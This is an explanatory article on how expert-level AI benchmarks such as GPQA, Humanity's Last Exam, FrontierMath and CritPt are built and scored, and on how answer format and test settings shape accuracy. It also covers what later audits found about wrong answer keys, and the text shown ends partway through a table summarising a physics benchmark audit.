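# Expert-level AI benchmarks: how they are built, how answer format changes scores, and how to read accuracy gains

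## What an expert-level benchmark measures and how an answer becomes a score

An expert-level benchmark is a fixed set of questions that specialists have written to be hard for both AI models and most educated people. Researchers put the questions to a model, check each response against the answer the benchmark's makers consider correct, and report the percentage that match. Whether that percentage can be read like an exam mark depends on details it doesn't show, such as the required answer format and how the tester ran the model.

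Expert-level benchmarks use questions that specialists themselves find hard. They were developed because older tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so near the attainable maximum that the tests no longer separated them. For several years the usual benchmark was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broad multiple-choice exam from 2021. Leading models now score above 90% on it, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

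### Four benchmarks

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. Most published scores come from GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with five or more options. The rest are called "exact-match", and their answers are numbers, expressions or short answers in words.

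FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has had 338 mathematics problems since a correction in June 2026, and the 43 hardest form a separate "Tier 4". According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model must return a Python object, often an integer or a symbolic expression, rather than choose from a list of options.

CritPt (Complex Research using Integrated Thinking – Physics Test) has 71 physics challenges modelled on small research projects, and 190 simpler checkpoints made by splitting up those challenges. The answers are numbers, symbolic expressions or short Python functions.

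Harder questions delay high scores, but sometimes only briefly. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3%, according to the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Scale Labs, which helped to make HLE, had already written that good results on MMLU and GPQA were no longer strong signals of progress. Every model that HLE's makers tested before release scored under 10%, but Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on the 2,158 questions without images. Scores on CritPt have more room to rise. The top score for a model without tools was 5.7% in 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7%. The company has nonetheless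 moved GPQA Diamond and the original versions of HLE and CritPt to a "legacy" list. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, its main index uses a refined 1,000-question HLE-Diamond and 40 hard challenges from a revised CritPt.

All four benchmarks consist of closed-ended questions, meaning that each question should have one definite final answer that a grader can check. CritPt describes its questions as "open-ended", but this means only that the model gets no list of answers to choose from. An answer produced without such a list is better called an open answer, and it can still be right or wrong.

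### From prompt to mark

One question together with its correct answer makes up an item, and the correct answer is the reference answer, or key. Here is an invented item, far easier than anything in CritPt:

> An electron is in the lowest energy state of a one-dimensional box of width L with impenetrable walls. One wall instantly moves outward, making the box 2L wide. What is the probability that a measurement finds the electron in the lowest energy state of the wider box?

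The tester sends this text to the model with some instructions, perhaps that the last line must begin with "Answer:". Suppose the model writes half a page in which it computes the overlap between the electron's old wave function and the new lowest state, gets 0.600, squares it, and ends with "Answer: 0.360". A program then cuts out that last figure, a step called extraction. The grader, which may be a rule, a program, another model or a person, compares 0.360 with the reference answer of 0.3603 (exactly 32/(9π²)). If the makers allow an error of 1%, 0.360 is close enough and the model gets a mark of 1. An answer outside that margin gets 0.

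The half page of working doesn't count toward the score. A model that recalled the figure from a textbook would also get 1, and a model that did all the physics correctly but then typed 0.306 would get 0. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that "I don't know" also gets 0 on HLE, as on most evaluations. A guess can therefore raise a model's score but not lower it.

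The way a program extracts answers from a model's responses can change the score. When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, two older models, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, averaged 15% over 16 runs, and a third averaged 13%. Random guessing would average 25%, since each question has four options. The models scored lower because the program gave no credit to any response that lacked the line "Answer:" followed by a letter, even if the model had reached the right answer. Their scores therefore partly reflect how well they followed the formatting instructions.

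Benchmarks differ in how they collect and grade answers. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) has the model solve the problem in any style first, then copy its result into a code template in a second turn, so that the formatting rules cannot disturb the reasoning. On FrontierMath, the model works with a Python tool and submits its answer through a separate tool. It has a budget of 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), must submit once it has used 660,000, and scores 0 if it never submits. HLE uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) prints the judge's instructions, which are to extract the final answer, compare it with the reference answer and reply yes or no, allowing a small margin for numerical results.

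### One question in four forms

An item's answer type is the form its answer must take. It can be a multiple-choice option, a number, a symbolic expression or free text, and the electron question can be written to require any of these.

As a multiple-choice question, it might offer (A) 0.25, (B) 0.36, (C) 0.50 and (D) 0.60. Grading is then easy because the program only compares letters. But an answer of B shows only that the model preferred 0.36 to the three alternatives. Each wrong option comes from a recognisable mistake: 0.60 is the overlap before squaring, 0.50 is the probability for the next level up, and 0.25 is the ratio of the two lowest energies. A model that can spot these mistakes may reach B by elimination without doing the integral, and one that guesses at random will be right one time in four. CritPt avoids the format for this reason. Where a yes-or-no question is unavoidable,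 it groups several related ones and gives credit only if every answer is right, so a model guessing on a group of three would get credit one time in eight.

The numerical form keeps the question but drops the options, so the model has to produce the value itself. The grader checks that value to within a chosen tolerance. In CritPt, the physicists set a range for each problem, and the default precision for exact results is 12 significant digits. A model can still guess some numerical answers. If the question had been about the second level of the wider box, the answer would have been exactly 1/2, which a model could easily guess. Zhu and colleagues warn that physics results are often values like 0, 1/2 or π, and they choose quantities that don't have such values.

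For the symbolic form, let the box expand to width λL, with λ any number greater than 1, and require a formula:

$$P(\lambda)=\frac{4\lambda^{3}\sin^{2}(\pi/\lambda)}{\pi^{2}(\lambda^{2}-1)^{2}}$$

This is a stricter check, because the answer has to hold for every width. A faulty formula with 8λ² in place of 4λ³ gives the correct number at λ = 2 and the wrong one at every other width, so it would have been marked correct on the numerical item. Grading is harder, though, because the grader must recognise equivalent expressions, such as 2(1 − cos(2π/λ)) where the key has 4 sin²(π/λ). CritPt's grader tries algebraic simplification with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and uses custom routines where that fails. If an expression is too unwieldy for either method, the model must instead submit a Python function, which the grader runs on test cases.

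A free-text answer is an open answer in words. To call for one, the question has to change slightly and ask in which energy level of the wider box a measurement is most likely to find the electron. The reference answer is "the first excited state". A model could also correctly write "n = 2" or "the second level", but a program that compares characters would reject both. A person or, more usually, an LLM judge therefore has to decide whether the answer means the same thing as the reference. Free-text answers let benchmark makers ask questions whose answers can't be given as a number or formula, such as the request to translate a Palmyrene tombstone inscription among HLE's published samples.

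### Accuracy over one attempt and over several

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. For a single pass through the benchmark that is all there is to it. But a model usually gives a different response each time, so testers often run it several times and then have to decide how to combine the marks. Suppose a model attempts four questions four times each:

| Question | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
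|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who stopped after the first attempt would report 25%, and one who saw only the second would report 75%. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts at each question. Here 8 of the 16 marks are 1, so mean@4 is 50%. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. The model solved Q1, Q2 and Q3 at least once, so pass@4 is 75%. The two measures are equal when k = 1, so a "pass@1" score averaged over several repeats is a mean@k score.

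Mean@k estimates how often a user who asks once will get a correct answer. Pass@k estimates how often at least one of k attempts will be correct, which is useful mainly when something else, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct attempt. Guessing also inflates pass@k. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so pure guessing on four-option questions gives a mean@4 of about 25% but a pass@4 of about 68%. If the answer were a number with several decimal places, guessing would leave both scores near zero.

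Zhu and colleagues report both a model's average accuracy over five runs of CritPt (mean@5) and a stricter figure, the share of challenges it solves consistently. GPT-5 without tools averaged 5.7% and consistently solved 4.3%. *GPQA*, in the public code library Inspect Evals, runs GPQA Diamond four times by default, while Epoch AI runs it 16 times for most models.

### Comparing models and comparing methods

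A score always reflects both a model and the method used to get answers from it, such as sampling one response, giving the model a search tool, or taking a vote over many samples. In the table above, the most common of the four answers would be correct for Q1 and Q3, but for Q2 only by luck.

CritPt's first results show how much a score can depend on how the model is run. GPT-5 scored 5.7% by itself, 10.6% with a tool for running code, and 12.6% with code and web search. In a more recent example, Hugging Face's *physics-intern* has several copies of a model take specialised roles and review one another's work. It raised Kimi K2.6's score on CritPt from 8% to 21.4%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 31.4% and took first place on the leaderboard from GPT 5.5 Pro, which had 30.6%. That result is fair for the system, but it doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at physics than GPT 5.5 Pro,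 because the GPT 5.5 Pro score comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs models on CritPt without any such system.

To make a fair comparison, a tester has to vary only the model or only the method. In practice, keeping the method fixed means using the same harness, which includes the prompt, tools, token budget and code used to run the model. Even small differences in the harness can affect scores. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not trace it further, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness).

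### What the evidence has to settle

If a new model or method gains ten points on one of these benchmarks, the gain might partly reflect agreement with mistakes in the answer key. For example, if the key to the electron question wrongly said 0.50, every model that did the physics correctly would lose a mark.

Humanity's Last Exam reports that models scored higher on its multiple-choice questions than on its exact-match ones. Because the two formats were used for different questions, the gap could come from the answer options or from easier material. Separating these explanations requires experiments that ask the same questions in different formats.

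Even if the questions are sound and the answer format doesn't distort the score, a higher score can support only a limited conclusion. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that high accuracy on its test would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself indicate that a model can do research on its own.

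## How experts write and check the questions: the makers' own records

How many faulty items a benchmark contains depends on who wrote the questions, how the makers chose among them, and how much of each answer somebody else worked through before release. The makers of HLE, GPQA and FrontierMath went about this in quite different ways. HLE's record has the most numbers, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives these counts:

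| Step in building HLE | Count |
|---|---|
| Contributors try out questions on AI models | more than 70,000 attempts |
| The models fail, so the question goes to human reviewers | about 13,000 questions |
| Reviewers and contributors refine the question into a candidate | about 6,000 questions |
| Organisers and experts approve it, and it stays in the final public set | 2,500 questions |

An attempt may be a reworked version of an earlier question, because HLE's makers encouraged contributors to revise some of the questions that models got right. The makers also kept some approved questions out of the public set.

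### Who wrote HLE, and under what rules

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. To attract them, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered US$500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Co-authorship depended only on acceptance, so a contributor gained as much from a question with an unnoticed mistake as from a sound one.

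Each submission had to include the question, the answer, a detailed solution, the subject, and the contributor's name and institution. Questions had to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and hard to answer with a simple web search. Contributors could use their own unpublished research or combine published findings in a way that took some thought. The makers banned open-ended questions, matters of interpretation and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

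These rules favour questions that are easy to grade but whose answer keys are hard to check. One published sample asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A program can grade the answer instantly because it is a single number, but confirming that the key is correct takes someone who knows hummingbird anatomy or can find the right paper. For some HLE questions there may be no such paper, because the contributor learned the answer through laboratory work. HLE's makers wanted questions like this because they test knowledge that isn't readily indexed on the internet, but they concede that outside reviewers often have trouble verifying these questions.

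The final set has about 1,900 exact-match questions and 600 multiple-choice ones. About 14% of the questions require the model to interpret an image.

### The test against AI models

Before any human reviewer saw a question, the contributor had to show that leading AI models couldn't answer it. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

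Allowing one correct answer makes a large difference. Suppose six models guess independently on a question with five options. The chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so a rule requiring every model to fail would reject about three in four of the questions that no model could solve. If one correct guess is allowed, 66% of them pass. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, HLE's makers encouraged the contributor to adjust the question, for instance by changing the number of options.

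These models could later correctly answer a question they had once got wrong, because a model's responses vary from run to run. On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. If the models had always answered the same way, they would have scored close to zero on the exact-match questions, regardless of how hard those questions were for anyone else. HLE's makers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, and they warn against reading much into small changes near zero. GPT-5, which was released after the exam and was not used to select the questions, scored 25.3%. Its developers could have seen the public questions, so HLE's makers list later models separately.

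### What a reviewer could check in five minutes

Questions that the models got wrong still had to pass two rounds of human review. Phan and colleagues used these rounds to remove questions that did not test advanced knowledge, since they point out that models can get such questions wrong too. The reviewers had graduate degrees, picked submissions in their own fields and scored them against a rubric. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose from the questions rated good or outstanding in the first round.

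Neither round required anyone to solve the question independently. Phan and colleagues allowed reviewers roughly three to five minutes per question and did not expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five. In that time, a specialist can check whether the wording is clear, there is one checkable answer and the solution looks competent. A specialist could even redo the electron integral from the previous section, but could not find a dropped factor of two in a long derivation or track down the one paper that contradicts the contributor.

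The limit is understandable given the number of submissions. Reviewing 13,000 questions once, at four minutes each, takes about 870 hours of specialist time. An hour of independent work on each would have taken 13,000 hours, and many questions would need longer.

HLE's makers ran two audits before release to find errors the reviewers had missed, each on a sample of 200 questions (the earlier preprint gives 300). They recruited students from top US universities to solve the sampled questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The first audit found recurring problems, including open-ended questions, answers that depended on rounded numbers, and submissions from authors with low acceptance rates. The makers removed or revised similar questions throughout the set and then audited a fresh sample.

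Their final estimate was that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public set, or about 385 of the 2,500 questions. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way. The estimate also depends on the auditors, since a student from outside the exact specialty might miss a real error or dispute a correct answer. The makers consider the rate normal for well-known machine-learning datasets, but it is large compared with the gains of a few points that people often use to rank models.

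### The public bounty and the private questions

Because the reviewers had not checked every solution, HLE's makers asked the public to look for mistakes after the first release. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* describes a bounty for significant errors, especially those that are harder to notice. The bounty closed on 21 March 2025. The organisers checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where appropriate. A bounty is a good way to remove errors, but it doesn't give a reliable count of them because people look hardest at the questions they know something about.

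The makers also compared models with and without search tools. They picked out the questions that a model got right only with search and removed those whose answers a person could easily find online. On 3 April 2025 they finalized the set at 2,500 questions. Scale Labs reported that models scored about the same on the final version as on the previous one.

Once a question is public, it can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. The private questions help detect this, because a model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably gained from such exposure. After the release, contributors sent in thousands more submissions, which the organisers used to build a second private set.

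On 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated fork of the exam, replacing some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. The fork had also undergone a year of internal checks and corrections from outside experts. The swap makes those corrections more important. If "easy" means that models get the question right, the removed questions had answer keys that several models had independently reproduced, and such keys are rarely wrong.

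### Why the filter collects bad items

Suppose a contributor submits the electron question with the correct key, 0.3603. Several of the models answer 0.360, and the question fails the test because it is too easy. If the key had wrongly been 0.50, those same answers would have counted as wrong, and the question would have gone on to human review as one that the best available AI systems answered incorrectly.

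A rule that keeps only the questions models fail will therefore remove many sound questions and hardly any with wrong keys. To see how much this matters, take 1,000 submissions of which 5% have wrong keys, and assume that all 50 of these survive. Of the 950 sound questions, only those that the models fail to solve survive. If b is the share of submissions with wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

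$$\text{share of bad items after filtering}=\frac{b}{b+(1-b)(1-s)}$$

The last column of this table adds a review that catches half of the bad items and rejects no sound ones:

| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left | Bad items left | Bad share | Bad share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% | 3% |
| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% | 8% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% | 21% |

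The contributors are equally careful in every row of the table, so the test gets worse only because the models get better. A team building another HLE with the best models of late 2026 as its filter would be nearer the bottom of the table than HLE's makers were in 2024.

The calculation is approximate, and the 5% is invented. The filter would remove some bad items, because a model can make the same mistake as the contributor or pick the wrongly marked option by luck. This would lower the shares in the table. But the table counts only wrong answer keys. Models also tend to fail ambiguous questions and questions with missing information, so including those would raise the shares.

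HLE's 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, a pass rate of 19%, for reviewers who had five minutes per question. As a rough estimate, if every attempt had been a separate question and 5% had had wrong answer keys, those 3,500 bad questions would have made up 27% of what reached the reviewers. The true figure could be well below or above that, since contributors reworked questions and nobody knows their real error rate.

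The makers argue that without filtering, the test would have been of little use from the start, because leading models had already saturated MMLU. In the example above, models that solve 90% of the sound questions would score 85.5% on the unfiltered set. Even a perfect model could reach only 95% because of the wrong answer keys, which leaves less than ten points for measuring progress. With the filter, reviewers also avoid spending time on questions that models can already answer.

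This is a good argument. The filter removes sound questions but adds no bad ones, so the same 50 bad questions make up a larger share of what remains. The remaining questions therefore need much closer checking than those in an ordinary exam. HLE's makers did not use the harshest version of the filter. They knew that their models answered some of the finished questions correctly on a second try, and they kept those questions.

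### GPQA: testing the questions on people

David Rein and colleagues, who made GPQA, had specialists write the questions and then tested them on two groups. The first group was experts with PhDs in the relevant field. The second was highly skilled people from outside that field, who could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour trying. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a public leaderboard of benchmark results, the experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%.

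Non-experts scored only about nine points above blind guessing after more than half an hour of searching, which supports the "Google-proof" in the test's name. But a wrong answer key would also lower non-experts' scores, just as it lowers models' scores. Experts help catch these errors because an expert who works through a question with a wrong key will usually reach a different answer, and the disagreement shows that something needs checking.

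The experts disagreed with the key in 35% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether the key, the question or the expert was wrong. Some of the disagreements were clearly the experts' own mistakes, and leaving out those that were identified raises their accuracy to 74%. The remaining 26% is a mixture of wrong keys, ambiguous questions and unidentified expert mistakes, and it can't be broken down further. It is the closest these figures come to an error rate for the questions, but it is better read as a rough ceiling than as an estimate. Artificial Analysis quotes the same 65% and 34% for the Diamond subset, but a subset chosen for difficulty and quality would be unlikely to exactly match the results for the full 448 questions.

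### FrontierMath: answers that are hard to guess

For FrontierMath, Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, writers of International Mathematical Olympiad questions and Fields Medal winners. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that a model could not have seen its solution in training data. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or even days. Besiroglu and colleagues mention no rule that rejected problems because a model could solve them, but the problems were hard enough that none of the six models they tested solved more than 2%.

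The answers tend to be large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and they are meant to leave less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly without doing the mathematics. One sample problem, for example, asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. The hummingbird question would have trouble meeting the 1% target, since the number of tendons attached to a small bone is unlikely to be large. Reviewers also looked for shortcuts, such as a pattern in small cases that would lead to the answer without understanding the problem.

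The model submits its answer as a Python function, which must return the type of object Epoch AI specifies within 30 seconds. A script then checks whether that object equals the reference answer. This avoids most disputes over wording and equivalent forms, but the reference answer can still be wrong. Such an error lowers scores more when the answer is hard to guess. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question will sometimes match a wrong reference answer, but practically no model will ever match a wrong 12-digit integer.

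Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random subsample and found that roughly 1 in 20 problems had an error that needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rates of other major machine-learning benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet, and promised more reviewing and larger error bounties. Epoch AI later reported, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, that 2% of problems had known uncorrected errors, and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. Both figures proved far too low when the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

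Experts made the early estimate by reviewing a random sample, which is the right method, but a review finds only the errors that the reviewer notices. A reviewer who reads a finished solution tends to follow the author's steps and can accept the author's mistake, which is less likely when the reviewer has to answer the question without seeing the solution.

### Eight chemists and 600 questions

*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tried independent answering on a large scale. The benchmark has 1,180 multiple-choice questions about why a molecule or reaction behaves as it does, each with a drawing and four possible explanations. Unlike the other benchmarks, its questions were written by a language model rather than by specialists. The model drew on explanations in published chemistry papers, and another model screened the questions. This makes an outside check more necessary. Eight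 chemists (five faculty members and three PhD or postdoctoral researchers) each answered the same 600 questions before seeing any text from the source papers.

On average, the chemists agreed with the key 73.3% of the time, with individual scores ranging from 68.3% to 80.0%. A single chemist's score would be as hard to interpret as GPQA's 65%, but eight answers to the same question make it much easier to tell a wrong key from a difficult question. If the key is wrong and another option is right, the chemists should tend to choose that option, whereas wrong answers to a question that is merely difficult should be spread across the other options.

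At least five of the eight chemists chose the key on 94.0% of the questions, and the key was the most popular option on 99.7%. On 414 questions, two or three chemists chose a wrong option, and on 321 of these they did not all choose the same one. Random choice among the three wrong options would give almost exactly that number, so there is little sign that the key left out a rival answer.

The chemists' scores also varied widely with specialty. One faculty member, an organic and medicinal chemist with more than 15 years of experience, marked which questions fell within his area. He answered 94.1% of those correctly, and 42.3% of the other chemistry questions. A reviewer with a doctorate in the right subject may therefore be close to an outsider on a given question, which is a concern for any benchmark that matches reviewers to questions by broad field.

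Agreement among the chemists shows that the answer in the key is the best of the four options, but it doesn't show that it would be the only acceptable answer if no options were given. Checking questions this way also takes a lot of expert time. Chen and colleagues needed 4,800 answers to check 600 questions. The same check would take much longer per question for FrontierMath, because a mathematician needs far more time to solve one of its problems than a chemist needs to answer a multiple-choice question about a drawing.

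Chen and colleagues kept questions whether or not models could answer them, so their data can also show how a filter would affect real questions. GPT-5.4 got 140 of the 600 questions wrong. On 36 of the 600 (6.0%), fewer than five chemists had chosen the key. GPT-5.4 missed 15 of these 36 (42%), compared with 22% of the others. If the makers had kept only the questions that GPT-5.4 failed, the share without a clear expert majority would have risen from 6.0% to 10.7%. Not all of those questions have wrong keys, and the increase is smaller than in the worked example, where the models fail every bad item. But the share still rises, and this filter uses only one model, whereas HLE's makers used up to six.

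## What expert audits found after release

HLE's makers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of its answer key. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for science, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. Both figures could be right, because 15.4% is an average over all subjects, and the chemistry and biology answers may be worse than most. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the FutureHouse audit as one reason for reviewing all 2,500 questions.

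### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues separately judged each question's problem statement, final answer and rationale (the contributor's worked solution). Outside specialists marked each part as valid or invalid. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, so the team could see where they repeatedly reached an answer other than the key. In-house experts then accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds to think that both the statement and the answer were correct, and 668 questions passed.

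The team then tried to repair the rest. Two groups of specialists independently proposed corrections, AI models generated more, and in-house experts chose from or combined the proposals. A repaired question still had to test what its author intended. The team repaired 1,143 questions and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain, because settling them would have required unstated assumptions, outside authorities or specialists it didn't have.

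It would be a mistake to read these counts as an error rate of 73%. Many repairs touched only the rationale, which plays no part in grading, and about half of the 1,832 questions that didn't pass unchanged already had a valid answer. The models' scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. Zhai and colleagues compared eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and gave detailed scores for seven of them. They also reported separate scores for the questions whose statement or answer they had changed:

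| Model | All questions, original | All questions, verified | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
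| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions, so if those questions account for its whole gain, they make up 10/38 of the set, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, 24% for Qwen and 29% for DeepSeek. So Zhai and colleagues changed the statement or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions, or about 560. Some of those changes were probably cosmetic, but the makers' figure of 15.4% still looks too low, and the 689 uncertain questions may contain more errors.

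The repairs did not change the order of the models on the full set, except to break a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. Zhai and colleagues all work at Alibaba, some of them in the team that develops Qwen, so they were correcting a benchmark used to score their employer's models. The scores show no sign of favouritism, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points and the other six models in the table gained an average of 9.2. They have published their corrections so others can check them.

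The changed questions look easier than the others. After repair, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the changed questions, compared with about 24% on the rest, a figure calculated by removing the changed questions from its original total. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures are 47% and about 31%. One likely reason is that HLE's filter let easy questions through if their answer keys were wrong. Another is that the remaining questions include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys. The repair process may also have contributed, because the AI models that proposed corrections had access to earlier models' answers. If the experts sometimes deferred to an answer that several models shared, the new key would favour models in general.

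Some repairs also depended on judgement. One question concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both draft and target. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips do the two calculations differently and get slightly different results. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could defend the original answer, and the question may have needed to specify whether to give the theoretical rate or the rate in practice.

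Zhai and colleagues cite the models' stated confidence as evidence that their repairs were sound. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. This is weak evidence, because any new answer key that agreed more often with a confident model would also lower the error. The models' confidence also rose by 2 to 11 points on questions with repaired statements, which is stronger evidence because the models never saw the key, so a change in the key can't explain the rise.

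The same data provide a rough check on FutureHouse's 30% figure. Among questions that didn't pass unchanged, 38% of those in biology and medicine had an invalid answer, as did at most 33% of those in chemistry. If each subject had the same share of unchanged questions as HLE as a whole, about 28% of all biology and medicine questions and at most 24% of all chemistry questions had invalid answers, which is reasonably close to FutureHouse's figure. In physics, however, the team couldn't reach a verdict on the problem statements of about two thirds of the questions that didn't pass unchanged.

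### FrontierMath, version 2

Outsiders could audit HLE because its questions are public, but Epoch AI had to audit FrontierMath itself because all but twelve sample problems are private. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, also has access to part of it. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after people had reviewed the problems.

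A month later Epoch AI released the corrected version, with 135 of the 350 original problems fixed and 12 removed, or 42% in total. That is about 30 more problems than the third flagged in May, so the later review must have found errors that the AI-assisted one had missed. Errors were no more common in the research-level problems of Tier 4 (19 of 50) than in Tiers 1–3 (128 of 300).

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". In a benchmark with exact answers, one wrong sign in the last line of a derivation makes the answer key useless. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the corrections covered the problem statements and the procedures for checking answers.

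Epoch AI found that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If each of the 147 errors made the key wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the old version. The old scores were therefore still useful for comparing models' mathematical ability, but they were a poor guide to how much of the test was left to solve.

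AI-assisted review, however, can expose a wrong answer key only when the model can solve the problem and repeatedly reaches a different answer. Any errors left in version 2 are therefore likely to be in problems that models still get wrong, unless human reviewers caught the errors in those problems.

### The physics audit: who made the mistake?

The most detailed audit so far, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also separates bad questions from bad grading. Physicists, most of them at Yale, examined six benchmarks. Three, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of HLE), CritPt, and CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, the study of solids and other systems of many interacting particles.

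The auditors gave each faulty case one of three labels. In a benchmark error, the question or the answer key is defective. In a grader error, both are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejected it. Only a model error, in which the model answered a sound question incorrectly, is a real failure. In one model error, on an HLE question about Feynman diagrams, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

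Some benchmark errors are easy to see. One HLE question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles separate pairs of stars in the sky. The answer key gave −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never more than 1. The contributor's algebra was correct until the last step, which should have given 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron was in flight and offers three times to choose from, but gives neither a distance nor a speed.

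| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 failed questions out of 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 failed questions out of 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failed questions out of 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 failed questions out of 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 questions | 30 | unknown | 2 |
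| CritPt | 56 of 70 challenges | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

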